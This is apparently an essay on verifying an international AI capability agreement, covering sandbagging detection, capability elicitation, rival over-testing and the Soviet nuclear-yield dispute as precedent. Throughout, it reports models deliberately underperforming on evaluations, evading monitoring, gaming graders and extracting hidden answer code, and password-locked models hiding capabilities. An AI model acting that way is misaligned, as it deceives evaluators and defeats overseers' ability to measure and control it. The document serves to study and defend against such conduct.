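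The two kinds of deception can also overlap. A developer could train its model to do badly on tests. This would look to inspectors as if the model were underperforming on its own, and the developer could claim to be as surprised as they were.

According to *Propensities Please* (2026), sandbagging is difficult to detect because it means performing below a true capability that may be unknown. Its experiment uses a comparison like the one in the table's second row, so it doesn't require knowing the true capability. The researchers gave a model a harmless task in two forms, once plainly and once with a note saying that it was a dangerous-capability evaluation and that any model that scored too high would have the capability removed. A lower score with the note suggests deliberate underperformance. The researchers had instructed the model to underperform on such evaluations, so the experiment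 doesn't show how often models do this unprompted. It would also miss a model that performed badly in both versions.

A different check comes from clinical psychology. A person who knows none of the answers on a multiple-choice test should score about as well as someone guessing, so a person who scores significantly worse must know some of the answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this check to small language models told to underperform, but the check failed to flag them. The models tended to favour answers in particular positions instead of avoiding the correct ones.

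### Experiments with deliberately hidden capabilities

To find out which elicitation techniques work, researchers need models whose hidden capabilities they already know. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studies models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Anyone with the password can measure a model's true capability, and testers without the password can try to recover that capability. The paper's stated scope excludes developers who deliberately hide capabilities from auditors and might also sabotage fine-tuning.

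*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) tests elicitation on ordinary password-locked models and on a new, harder kind trained by circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing. It compares three families of techniques. Prompting changes only the text the model receives, activation steering changes the numbers inside the model as it runs (its activations), and fine-tuning changes its weights.

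| Task | Prompting | Activation steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| multiple-choice questions | recovered the capability of both kinds of model | failed | the recommended method |
| writing code, circuit-broken models | failed | failed | recovered the capability |

Combining techniques also improved the results. Hofstätter and colleagues conclude that testers who can fine-tune should do so. Fine-tuning access is therefore one of the main points to bargain over in an agreement. An inspected party that refused it could prevent inspectors from eliciting a hidden coding skill, even if it let them use any prompt.

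Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) have since overturned part of this in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. They record a model's activations when it answers honestly and when it underperforms, and find the direction in which the two sets differ. Ordinary steering adds a push in that direction, whereas their method sets the activations to the position they have when the model is honest. In one model, accuracy stayed low until the activations were moved about 60% of the way to that position and then jumped, which helps explain why a smaller push fails.

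On eleven password-locked models, the method recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between hidden and honest performance on multiple-choice questions. It worked as well as fine-tuning and left the weights unchanged. Adding random noise to a model, the technique proposed in the 2024 paper on noise injection, failed on all eleven. Le and colleagues also tried their method on three of the password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released:

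| Released model | Share of the hidden gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 99% |
| Mistral-7B, base version | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44% |

Le and colleagues' method also worked on a model with no password. They had trained this model to answer wrongly whenever the text suggested an evaluation. It scored 4% on such text and 85% otherwise, and the method recovered 99% of the difference.

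But the method needs access to the model's internals, so an inspected party that allowed only black-box testing would block it along with fine-tuning. It also needs examples of honest performance for comparison, though two to five pairs were enough in the experiments. Examples from school science questions also unlocked hidden knowledge of hazardous subjects, which would help inspectors who had seen the model answer honestly only on harmless topics. Circuit-broken models still resisted the method. The results for code came from models that Le and colleagues had built themselves, so it is unclear whether the method would work on a better-hidden coding skill.

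### Recovering a capability and proving concealment

A rival that alleges cheating has to show that the model was underperforming, without also accusing honest developers. Getting a higher score from the model is not enough. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a contest between two teams from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test. The other three were honest, but the team was allowed to give them odd habits that might look suspicious. The second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

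In the first round, the testers had 160 person-hours and could examine the models' outputs and internals but not train the models. They judged one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labeling all three honest models as sandbaggers. In the second round, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models, and they judged two correctly.

One honest model was a small, weak model padded with extra layers that did nothing. The testers expected a model of its size to be more capable, and they became suspicious when it kept repeating commands that had already failed. An automated analyst wrongly flagged another honest model, partly because its score of 49.9% was close to half. Either mistake could lead one state to accuse another of violating a treaty.

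Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But similar training also raised an honest model's score on a science test by 10 points, so a sharp rise after training doesn't prove that anyone hid anything. The testers also lacked the time during the contest to train the second sandbagger on the hacking tasks where it underperformed. A later check found that this would have raised its score by about 35 points.

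Taylor and colleagues say that their set-up resembles one in which a malicious developer tries to fool evaluators. They caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for reasons of their own. The contest also can't give reliable error rates, because it had only ten models, including a practice round, and one team of testers.

The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally...* reports on another study, in which the testers had only weaker AI models to help supervise training. They first trained a sandbagging model to copy a weaker model's answers, then rewarded it for good answers of its own. This recovered 88–99% of its performance. When the model could tell training from real use, the figure fell to 36% in mathematics and 60% in science. Treaty inspectors working in a sealed environment that both governments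 had approved might have the same problem, because the security arrangements could show the model that it was not in ordinary use.

Developers may be unable to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on evaluations, in their own models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection when the company pushed it to evade monitoring. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, OpenAI's system card says the company "would likely be unable to catch it" if Astra did this covertly. This is not evidence that Astra sandbags habitually, but it does mean that a developer could honestly deny knowing about sandbagging while its model was doing it, and that a dishonest developer could give the same denial.

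According to the 2026 results, inspectors can now sometimes recover a hidden capability without fine-tuning if they have access to the model's internals and some examples of honest behaviour. But they still cannot reliably tell from a low score whether anyone intended it to be low, or who did.

### Hard tests in private, weak tests for inspectors

The main objection to this argument is that weak elicitation mostly harms the developer, which needs accurate results for its own safety decisions. A company that doesn't know how well its model can hack doesn't know which safeguards the model needs or how carefully to guard the weights. A developer that wants to advertise its model also has a commercial reason to elicit well.

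The objection is a good reason not to expect developers to remain ignorant, but a developer could still test twice. In the example, it could run the hacking tasks at 100M tokens, learn that its model scores 62% and choose safeguards to match, then offer the inspectors 1M tokens. At the prices AISI paid for its hacking tests, running 100 tasks at 100M tokens each would cost only about $2,000.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres could keep a register of what their chips do, so that other states can check for large training runs. A test that uses only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing would hardly show up in that register, so inspectors would need evidence from inside the developer to detect it.

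If developers need accurate results, they probably have them on file, and several employees know about them, which gives inspectors some hope of obtaining them. Charnock and colleagues describe increasing levels of disclosure, from a yes-or-no statement about internal tests, through a description of the methods, to full reports and transcripts. OpenAI told METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

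A developer's statement that its results do not contradict the inspectors' score would be too weak here. A developer that had measured 62% at 100M tokens could truthfully say this about a score of 38% at 1M tokens. Inspectors would do better to ask for the highest score the developer had recorded on the tasks, along with the model version, budget, harness and safeguards used, and then try to reproduce it. Full transcripts would help them judge whether a poor result came from the model's limits or from a poor test.

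A developer willing to mislead inspectors might also withhold files, so testimony from staff matters. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and note that both have strong precedent. Employees could say who chose the 1M budget and whether that person had seen the higher score, which could establish intent. Staff at AI companies do sometimes speak out. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is sandbagging on safety-related tasks, though this is a worry rather than a finding, and it concerns the model, not concealment by the company. Telling a foreign inspectorate that one's own government had arranged a weak test would probably take more courage, especially in a country that treats such disclosures as espionage.

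Independent checks inside the companies would make both files and testimony more reliable. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers, and seven received 0% for involving internal auditors. The scores reflect written commitments, so actual practice may be better. But an inspector who asked one of those seven developers for its test records might find that nobody independent had checked whether they were complete.

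A developer could also avoid leaving an incriminating record by never running the demanding test. It would then not know what its own model could do, which is the problem the objection describes.

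## Why a rival tests aggressively, and when its result is unfair

A developer that runs hard tests in private and offers inspectors only weak ones gives rivals a good reason to insist on hard tests of their own. Some rivals would insist on them anyway, because they benefit from a finding of violation even when it is wrong.

### What a rival stands to gain

The most obvious motive is to slow a competitor. If a reported violation requires a developer to stop training or withdraw its model, a rival that is six months behind could catch up while the two governments argue, even if the inspectors later clear the developer. A government that already wants to leave the agreement could cite the reported violation as its reason. One that wants to stay could offer to drop the accusation in return for, say, looser controls on chip exports.

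A rival can also gain from testing whatever the verdict, because it learns about the model. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes a similar point about monitoring training runs, where even summary reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Testers who spent three months fine-tuning a model and writing harnesses for it would probably learn far more. Negotiations over a nuclear test ban faced the same problem, because inspectors could help to tell explosions from earthquakes but could also spy. In early 1963 the Soviet Union proposed three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley explains that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

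The last motive, fear of missing a real danger, is legitimate. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the agreement to prevent premature superintelligence, argue that parties with little trust in each other must be able to verify compliance to their own satisfaction. But a rival with only this motive may test as hard as a hostile one. Suppose it loses 1 point from a false alarm, 2 from a violation that the testers detect and 10 from one that they miss. If q is the probability that the model breaches the agreement, the rival loses 10q points on average by passing the model and 2q + (1 − q) by failing it. It therefore does better to fail the model whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11%, even though it gains nothing from a false accusation.

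High effort alone therefore doesn't show bad faith. Opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley describes this as a real possibility, but one whose importance in practice depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents could stress the assumptions most favourable to a cheat. He expects that some technical objections to an AI agreement will likewise expose real defects, while others will be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". A demand for 1B tokens per task could be either. The dispute over Soviet nuclear yields, described in the next section, was hard to settle for similar reasons.

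### What a success and a failure each prove

If a model breaks into a test network and the testers keep a full record, they have shown that it can do so under those conditions. A failure proves less, because the model may lack the skill or the testers may have written a poor prompt. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a score is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

A rival might conclude that a success can never mislead, because no model can do what it is unable to do. A small calculation shows what this leaves out. Suppose that there is an even chance, before the test, that a model has the forbidden skill. Let e be the probability that the test produces a success if the model has the skill, and f the probability that it produces one if the model does not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the skill is e / (e + f) after a success and (1 − e) / (2 − e − f) after a failure.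 These are the results for three invented tests:

| Test | e | f | Probability of the skill after a success | Probability of the skill after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low effort, careful | 60% | 2% | 97% | 29% |
| high effort, careful | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |
| high effort, careless | 95% | 30% | 76% | 7% |

More effort makes a failure much more convincing, and it doesn't make a success less convincing as long as the testers keep f low. In the careless test, the testers work just as hard, but almost a quarter of the accusations that follow a success would be false.

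f can rise because the model cheats. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old test records and found models that had passed coding and hacking tests by looking up walkthroughs and answers online. It also found grader gaming, in which a model exploits the way the test is scored. Every model that AISI has checked for cheating attempted it, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. A rival that doesn't read the transcripts could therefore make a false accusation without doing anything improper. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer could argue that its model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous, recommends giving independent reviewers the transcripts and a report on the elicitation.

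Over-elicitation can also mislead. Testers raise f if they supply the skill they report. If they only exceed the intended effort, as in the false alarm at 1B tokens in the earlier worked example, the success is genuine but irrelevant.

### Telling revealed capabilities from added ones

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) use "elicitation" more narrowly than it has been used so far, to mean training that raises the likelihood of behaviour the model could already produce in practice. They call training that makes new behaviour possible in practice "creation".

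Their argument uses a standard result about training with rewards. If the training rewards good answers but penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour, the ideal new probability of an answer y is

q(y) = p(y) · exp(R(y) / β) / Z

Here p(y) is the original probability of the answer, R(y) is its reward, β is the strength of the penalty for drifting, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a model gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, and R/β is 9.2 higher for the right answer than for any wrong one, training multiplies the odds of the right answer by e^9.2, or about 10,000. Its probability rises from 0.1% to 91%, so the score jumps even though the model could already produce the answer. But if p(y) is zero, the answer's probability after training is also zero, whatever the reward.

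In practice, language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so Li and Liu ask what a model can reach with a limited budget for attempts, search and training. They conclude that a higher score doesn't by itself show whether training has created a capability. The answer depends on the budget, so two governments that assume different budgets could disagree about whether the same training revealed a capability or added it.

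*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) describes a possible measurement, which adds up how much information a model absorbs from its training examples. For each example, it takes the model's prediction error just before training on that example and subtracts the error the finished model still makes on new ones.

Suppose two hypothetical models train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with an error of 1 bit per question, and finish at 0.1 bits. One reaches that level after 20 questions and has absorbed about 20 × 0.9 = 18 bits. The other improves steadily over all 1,000 and has absorbed about 450. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the second model had to learn much more from the examples. The method is not ready for inspectors, because the paper supports it only with proofs and toy models, and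 a model can also improve quickly at first because it has merely learned the format of the answers.

Inspectors could meanwhile use three rougher checks. No known publication proposes them as a set, but each builds on related work:

- **A weaker reference model.** The testers give the same help to a model that all parties agree is well below the threshold. If it succeeds too, the help probably supplied the capability.
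- **Cost.** They compare the cost of the help with the cost of building the capability afresh, without the tested model. If the two are close, the model contributed little.
- **A realistic user.** They ask whether the people the agreement is worried about could do the same.

The check on realistic users has the most support. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, aims for elicitation comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out, but leaves open how much is enough. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* compares the labour and skill of the testers with those of the users they stand in for. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone-wolf terrorists it represents. In an agreement between states, though, the realistic user may be an army with more staff than the testers. The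 check also fails if the danger is an AI system acting on its own, because such a system might use capabilities that no human tester had discovered, as Barnett and Thiergart warn.

The scores below are invented. They show four kinds of help that each take a model over a threshold of 50%:

| Help | Tested model without help | Tested model with help | Weaker model without help | Weaker model with help |
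|---|---|---|---|---|
| training on 2,000 examples of the banned task | 30% | 70% | 5% | 65% |
| expert hints during the run | 30% | 60% | 5% | 15% |
| a harness that calls a stronger model | 30% | 80% | 5% | 79% |
| 1,000 attempts, only the best counted | 30% | 90% | 5% | 40% |

### Fine-tuning on the banned task

The weaker model rises from 5% to 65% with the same training, so most of the measured ability came from the examples. The result would look different if the weaker model had reached only 8%, or if the tested model had needed only five examples. Redwood Research gives an extreme case. If testers train a model directly to behave harmfully whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt, it may learn to do so, and "probably even GPT-2", a small model from 2019, could learn it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* notes that better demonstrations can produce better performance, so a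 rival with better experts could get a higher score from the same model.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) report a more careful version of such a test. They fine-tuned gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition challenges, none at professional level, and tested it on professional ones. This separation makes it harder for testers to teach the model the answers. Its hacking score rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. Its scores on many biology tests rose substantially, but partly because it had stopped refusing.

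Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Fine-tuning would be a realistic shortcut for such an attacker. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that tests of an open model should cover a reasonable range of the changes a malicious party could make. A state that controls the developer of a closed model can also retrain it in this way, though ordinary users can't.

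The comparison works only if the reference model receives the same training. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models they compared against, and they acknowledge that this understates the worst those models could do. An inspectorate that also skipped this fine-tuning would make the tested model look more exceptional than it is.

### Expert hints during the run

Hints raise the weaker model only to 15%, so the tested model must be contributing something when it reaches 60%. This comparison is inconclusive, though, because a weaker model may be unable to use the hints. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and the model has a 10% chance of finding each one. Its chance of completing the attack alone is one in ten billion, too low for it to succeed in any realistic number of attempts. If an expert's hints raise the chance at each step to 90%, the model completes the attack about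 35% of the time. Li and Liu would describe the unaided attack as lying behind a barrier, because the model has to get through a series of unlikely steps to succeed.

Wallace and colleagues found a similar contrast in five simulated networks that their models had to attack. No model succeeded in any of them without hints.

Testers can easily compare the expert's time with and without the AI. An expert who spends three hours giving hints on an attack that would take them four hours alone has saved one hour. If the agreement limits what AI can do by itself, a rival that counts the hinted success as a violation is over-eliciting. Hints do belong in the test if the agreement limits how much AI can speed up a skilled attacker, but the testers should then measure the hour saved instead of whether the attack succeeds. A military hacking unit with its own experts could realistically supply such hints,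 but a novice could hardly do so.

### A harness that calls a stronger model

The tested model scores 80% in this harness and the weaker one scores 79%, so it hardly matters which one the testers use. They could confirm this by running the stronger model in the harness on its own. If it still scores about 80%, the capability already exists without the tested model, and anyone with access to the stronger model would have it without further development.

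One realistic exception arises when the stronger model refuses dangerous requests. An attacker may get round this by splitting a task into parts that look harmless, and using a model without safeguards to plan the attack and handle the parts that the stronger model refuses. Such a pair could be more dangerous than either model alone, but in the table the weaker model does this job almost as well, so the testers could fairly attribute only the extra percentage point to the tested model.

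### A thousand attempts, with only the best counted

Testers often report pass@k, which *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) defines as the expected share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, a model solves a problem with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.1% and k = 1,000, this comes to 63%, so a skill that almost never appears in a single attempt can dominate the reported score.

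Li and Liu would count such a skill as one the model already has, provided the budget allows 1,000 attempts. The weaker model's 40% supports this, since persistence alone doesn't reach the threshold. The check would give a different result on a multiple-choice test with four options. A model that knew nothing would get nearly full marks, because 20 random guesses include a right answer 99.7% of the time.

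A realistic user also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. A hacker can see whether an attack has worked, but someone with 1,000 versions of a laboratory procedure would have to try them out. Wallace and colleagues had many copies of their biology model vote on each answer, but the scores did not improve.

They also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. They think this may be feasible for well-resourced attackers who work offline, for example by searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. AISI paid about $10 for each long attempt on its own hacking tasks. At that price, 1,000 attempts would cost $10,000 per task, and it might be cheaper to hire a skilled person if the task would take them a day. The same result could therefore count as fair evidence or as over-elicitation,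 depending on the agreement.

A rival could also keep adding attempts until the score crossed 50%, then report the final number of attempts as if it had planned that number from the start. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety testing, recommends that testers choose the number of attempts before the test and report results both per attempt and cumulatively. The table would then show the 30% next to the 90%.

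### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

Testers who give no improper help still have to decide how to score what the model did. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures time horizons at a success rate of 50%, whereas AISI used 80%. It counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

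The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts. The last column applies an invented limit of 20 hours:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Verdict with a 20-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | pass |
| discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | violation |
| count it as success | over 270 hours | not reported | violation |

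METR wrote that "we do not consider any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement". When it discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, is far outside the range the test can measure. Under the standard method, by contrast, Sol scored roughly the same as Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6.

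An inspected party would defend the 11.3 hours by pointing out that this is METR's usual method and that copying a hidden answer is not software engineering. A rival would reply that getting at hidden files takes skill and that a model used in a real attack wouldn't have to follow a test's rules. That reply has some force if the agreement limits hacking, but none if it limits the ability to write software. Neither argument would make the figures reliable. The intervals for 11.3 and 71 hours both include the 20-hour limit, so the data don't firmly support a pass or a violation.

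Before scoring begins, a rival could also influence how much the model cheats. METR believes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Vague instructions might therefore lead the model to take more forbidden shortcuts, which a rival could count as successes.

METR concluded that Sol's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this changed none of its conclusions. A suspicious government would probably not accept reassurance that depended on the inspected party's own figures.

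The choice of scoring rule can change a test's conclusions even when nobody cheats. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, rescored existing records from AgentDojo, a test of how often attackers hijack AI agents. Under the published rule, attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.0 in 21% of cases and against GPT-4o-mini in 27%. Under another documented but disputed rule, the figures were 32% and 20%, which reversed the order of the two models. Claude 3.5 ranked safest under both rules.

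Qin and Tong recommend asking which claims hold under every admissible rule. For Sol, all three estimates are above 10 hours, so a limit of 10 hours would give the same verdict each time, though some doubt would remain because the interval of 5 to 40 hours extends below that limit. With any limit between about 12 and 270 hours, the treatment of cheating could decide the verdict. Reproducing the rival's finding, one of the safeguards discussed later, would not expose this problem, because a second team that also counted cheating as success could honestly find the same violation.

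## The dispute over Soviet nuclear yields, 1974 to 1990

The dispute over Soviet nuclear yields is probably the closest precedent for an AI capability threshold that a rival tests. On 3 July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to a yield of 150 kilotons (kt), roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves, and for much of the next sixteen years it suspected or accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit.

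van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe how the two leaders arrived at 150 kt. The US arms control agency had recommended 75 kt, and Nixon arrived in Moscow proposing 100, but his defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits. The limit took effect on 31 March 1976. The US Senate didn't consent to ratification until 1990, but both governments said that they were complying.

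### From a seismic wave to a yield

An underground explosion sends seismic waves through the Earth. The first to arrive at a distant station is usually the P wave, which compresses and stretches the rock as it travels. Seismologists measure the size of the P wave's largest swing, take the logarithm and correct for distance. The average over many stations is the explosion's magnitude. An increase of one unit means the waves are ten times as large.

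To convert a magnitude into a yield, they need explosions of known yield for comparison. The United States had these mainly from its own site in Nevada. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give this formula for large explosions in Nevada:

log10(yield in kt) = 1.25 · magnitude − 4.95

An increase of 0.1 in magnitude therefore raises the estimated yield by a third. The constants that the US government used were secret.

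The formula overestimates yields at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, so it absorbs less. An explosion of the same yield therefore produces a larger signal from Semipalatinsk than from Nevada.

American scientists had seen this effect on their own territory. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80 kt device on an Alaskan island. The Nevada formula gave its yield as 300 kt.

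Analysts had to subtract a correction from each Soviet magnitude before using the formula, but they disagreed about how large it should be. The table applies four values of the correction to two magnitudes. According to Evernden and Marsh, Soviet tests reached magnitude 5.8 just after the limit took effect and 6.2 within a few years.

| Correction | Where it comes from | Yield at magnitude 5.8 | Yield at magnitude 6.2 |
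|---|---|---|---|
| none | US practice before 1977 | 200 kt | 630 kt |
| 0.2 | US government's choice in 1977 | 112 kt | 355 kt |
| 0.35 | a lower estimate for Semipalatinsk | 73 kt | 230 kt |
| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh's preferred value for Semipalatinsk | 55 kt | 173 kt |

With no correction, the estimated yield of the larger test is more than four times the limit, which would be hard to explain as an accident. A correction of 0.45 reduces the estimate to 15% over the limit.

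### How the correction shaped the charge of cheating

When the limit took effect, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began to report Soviet yields well above 150 kt. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the centre's estimates needed a correction, but it recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test.

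Evernden and Marsh give this value as 0.2 and say the government set it "by bureaucratic fiat", despite evidence for at least 0.40. If the right value was 0.45, using 0.2 would have made a 150 kt Soviet test appear to be 308 kt.

A government that fears missed violations more than false alarms may reasonably choose a low correction, which raises its yield estimates. But a deliberately high estimate is poor evidence for an accusation, because it will exceed the limit even when the other side complies.

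Several methods supported a larger correction. Surface waves, which travel along the Earth's crust, largely bypass the hot rock that weakens P waves under Nevada. For 33 Soviet explosions, Evernden and Marsh found that uncorrected P waves gave yields three to four times as high as surface waves did. P waves also travel more slowly through rock that weakens them, and a comparison of travel times gave a correction of 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. A third method, based on the mix of frequencies in the waves, reportedly gave 0.35.

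Intelligence about Soviet weapons also supported the larger correction. The CIA had estimated, without using seismology, that several new Soviet missiles carried warheads of 300 to 600 kt. A correction of 0.2 put five large tests held at the Arctic site of Novaya Zemlya before the limit at 600 to 800 kt, which matched no known purpose for Soviet warheads. A correction of 0.35 put them at 400 to 500 kt.

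Even so, Evernden and Marsh's own estimates for the largest tests at Semipalatinsk since 1978 stayed above the limit, with an average of about 175 kt and a range of 155 to 195 kt. They suggested that the tests may have been slightly too large, that the correction may still have been too small, or that the properties of the rock or small errors in the formula may have raised the estimates. They expected the explanation to be seismological, since they saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kt instead of 150.

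That expectation was reasonable but unproven. A correction of 0.5 instead of 0.45 would bring the yield estimated from a magnitude of 6.2 down to exactly 150 kt. The 5 to 10 kt statistical error they calculated for the average assumes that the formula is right, so it can't rule out an error in the correction.

Evernden also had a stake in the argument, because he had helped discover the difference between the sites and had written a report on it for the US arms control agency in 1977. The view of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is stronger evidence, because the laboratory designed nuclear weapons and had little to gain from clearing the Soviet Union. According to letters from one of its senior scientists, the laboratory concluded in internal documents that there was no evidence of cheating.

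### The case against the Soviet Union

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, made the opposing case in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), claiming that some Soviet tests had apparently reached 350 to 400 kt. Evernden and Marsh's formula gives a yield close to this for a magnitude of 6.2 with the government's correction of 0.2.

The Heritage Foundation's best argument compared Soviet tests at the same site. Waves from these tests pass through the same rock, so any error in the correction cancels out. The Heritage Foundation calculated that Soviet yields had roughly doubled after 1978. If the later tests were within the 150 kt limit, the earlier ones must have been below 75 kt, and the Soviet Union must have stayed below half the treaty limit for almost three years. The Heritage Foundation did not believe this, given the Soviet record on other agreements and the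 military value of large tests.

The comparison does show that Soviet yields rose, by a factor of about three in the table, whichever correction one uses. Inferring cheating from this rise requires a guess about what the Soviet Union wanted to test. Both countries had been free to test large warheads for almost two years before the limit took effect, so the Soviet Union may have had little need for large tests straight afterwards.

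The Heritage Foundation also distrusted the treaty's plan for exchanging data. After ratification, each country was to disclose the yields of two past explosions from each geologically distinct test area, so that the other could calibrate its formula. A Soviet government that was cheating could understate both figures, and every later test would then look smaller than it was. The Heritage Foundation wanted Americans to measure Soviet explosions at the test site instead. The objection was sound, but it is harder to believe that concern for verification motivated it, because the Heritage Foundation opposed the treaty even with effective verification. It wanted the United States to test larger weapons.

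The Reagan administration told Congress in March 1987 that a number of Soviet tests constituted a "likely violation". Defense Department witnesses said that seismic estimates had a factor-of-two uncertainty, so a test measured at 150 kt might have been 300 kt. They argued that tests of 300 to 450 kt could have military value because most Soviet missile warheads were by then around 500 kt. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, describes remote seismic estimates as too inaccurate for effective verification.

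These are reasons to want better measurements, but they don't show that a violation is likely. In June 1988, the director of the arms control agency seemed to treat uncertainty about compliance as evidence of a violation, which would make an accusation stronger the less the accuser knows. He testified that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave this as his reason for saying that violations were likely.

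*Lies that stopped a test ban*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1988, goes further, calling the accusations "known to be false when first made". But its abstract allows that Reagan and his secretaries of state and defence may have been misinformed, so the article doesn't establish that they lied.

### What the Office of Technology Assessment found

Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment to examine the dispute. The office's report, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), separates random error, which varies unpredictably from one test to the next, from systematic error, which pushes every estimate in the same direction. A wrong correction for Semipalatinsk is a systematic error.

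A factor-of-two uncertainty means that 95% of the estimates for a 150 kt explosion should fall between 75 and 300 kt. If the error is random, a 300 kt test has less than one chance in 40 of appearing to be 150 kt or less. The chance that two such tests would both appear that small is about one in 1,600. A country that cheated would also risk an error in the other direction, which could make a 300 kt test look like 450 kt, a risk the Defense Department's warning did not mention.

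That reassurance doesn't extend to systematic error. If the United States had used a correction that was much too large, it would have underestimated one Soviet test after another. The Office of Technology Assessment accepts that a state could exploit such an error if it knew of it. Its remedy is calibration, in which scientists measure the seismic waves from explosions of independently known yield at the Soviet site and work out how the waves relate to yield there.

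It also recommends combining several kinds of wave. If n independent methods each have a factor-of-two uncertainty, together they have an uncertainty of

2^(1/√n)

This comes to 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three. The official figure for Soviet tests was still 2, but most seismologists thought 1.5 was achievable. At the Nevada test site, where scientists knew the geology and past yields, the figure was 1.3.

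About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests, depending on the method, had central estimates above the 150 kt limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many had estimates above the limit. A country that tests right up to the limit should expect this, since about half of its tests at exactly 150 kt will measure higher. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet pattern was consistent with compliance.

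It compared the problem to a speed limit of 55 mph, where the police ignore a radar reading of 58.7. By the same standard, an estimate would have to reach about 180 to 190 kt before one could conclude that a violation had probably occurred. The two governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations.

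The US standard for adequate verification became stricter during the dispute. In 1974 the government considered yield estimates good enough if they were accurate to within a factor of two. By the late 1980s it wanted a factor of 1.3, the accuracy it claimed for a new American system of on-site measurement. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that many people believed the government had chosen the standard to fit the system.

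### The dispute over on-site measurement

The new system, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushed the cable, and instruments recorded how fast the cable shortened. Analysts calculated the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

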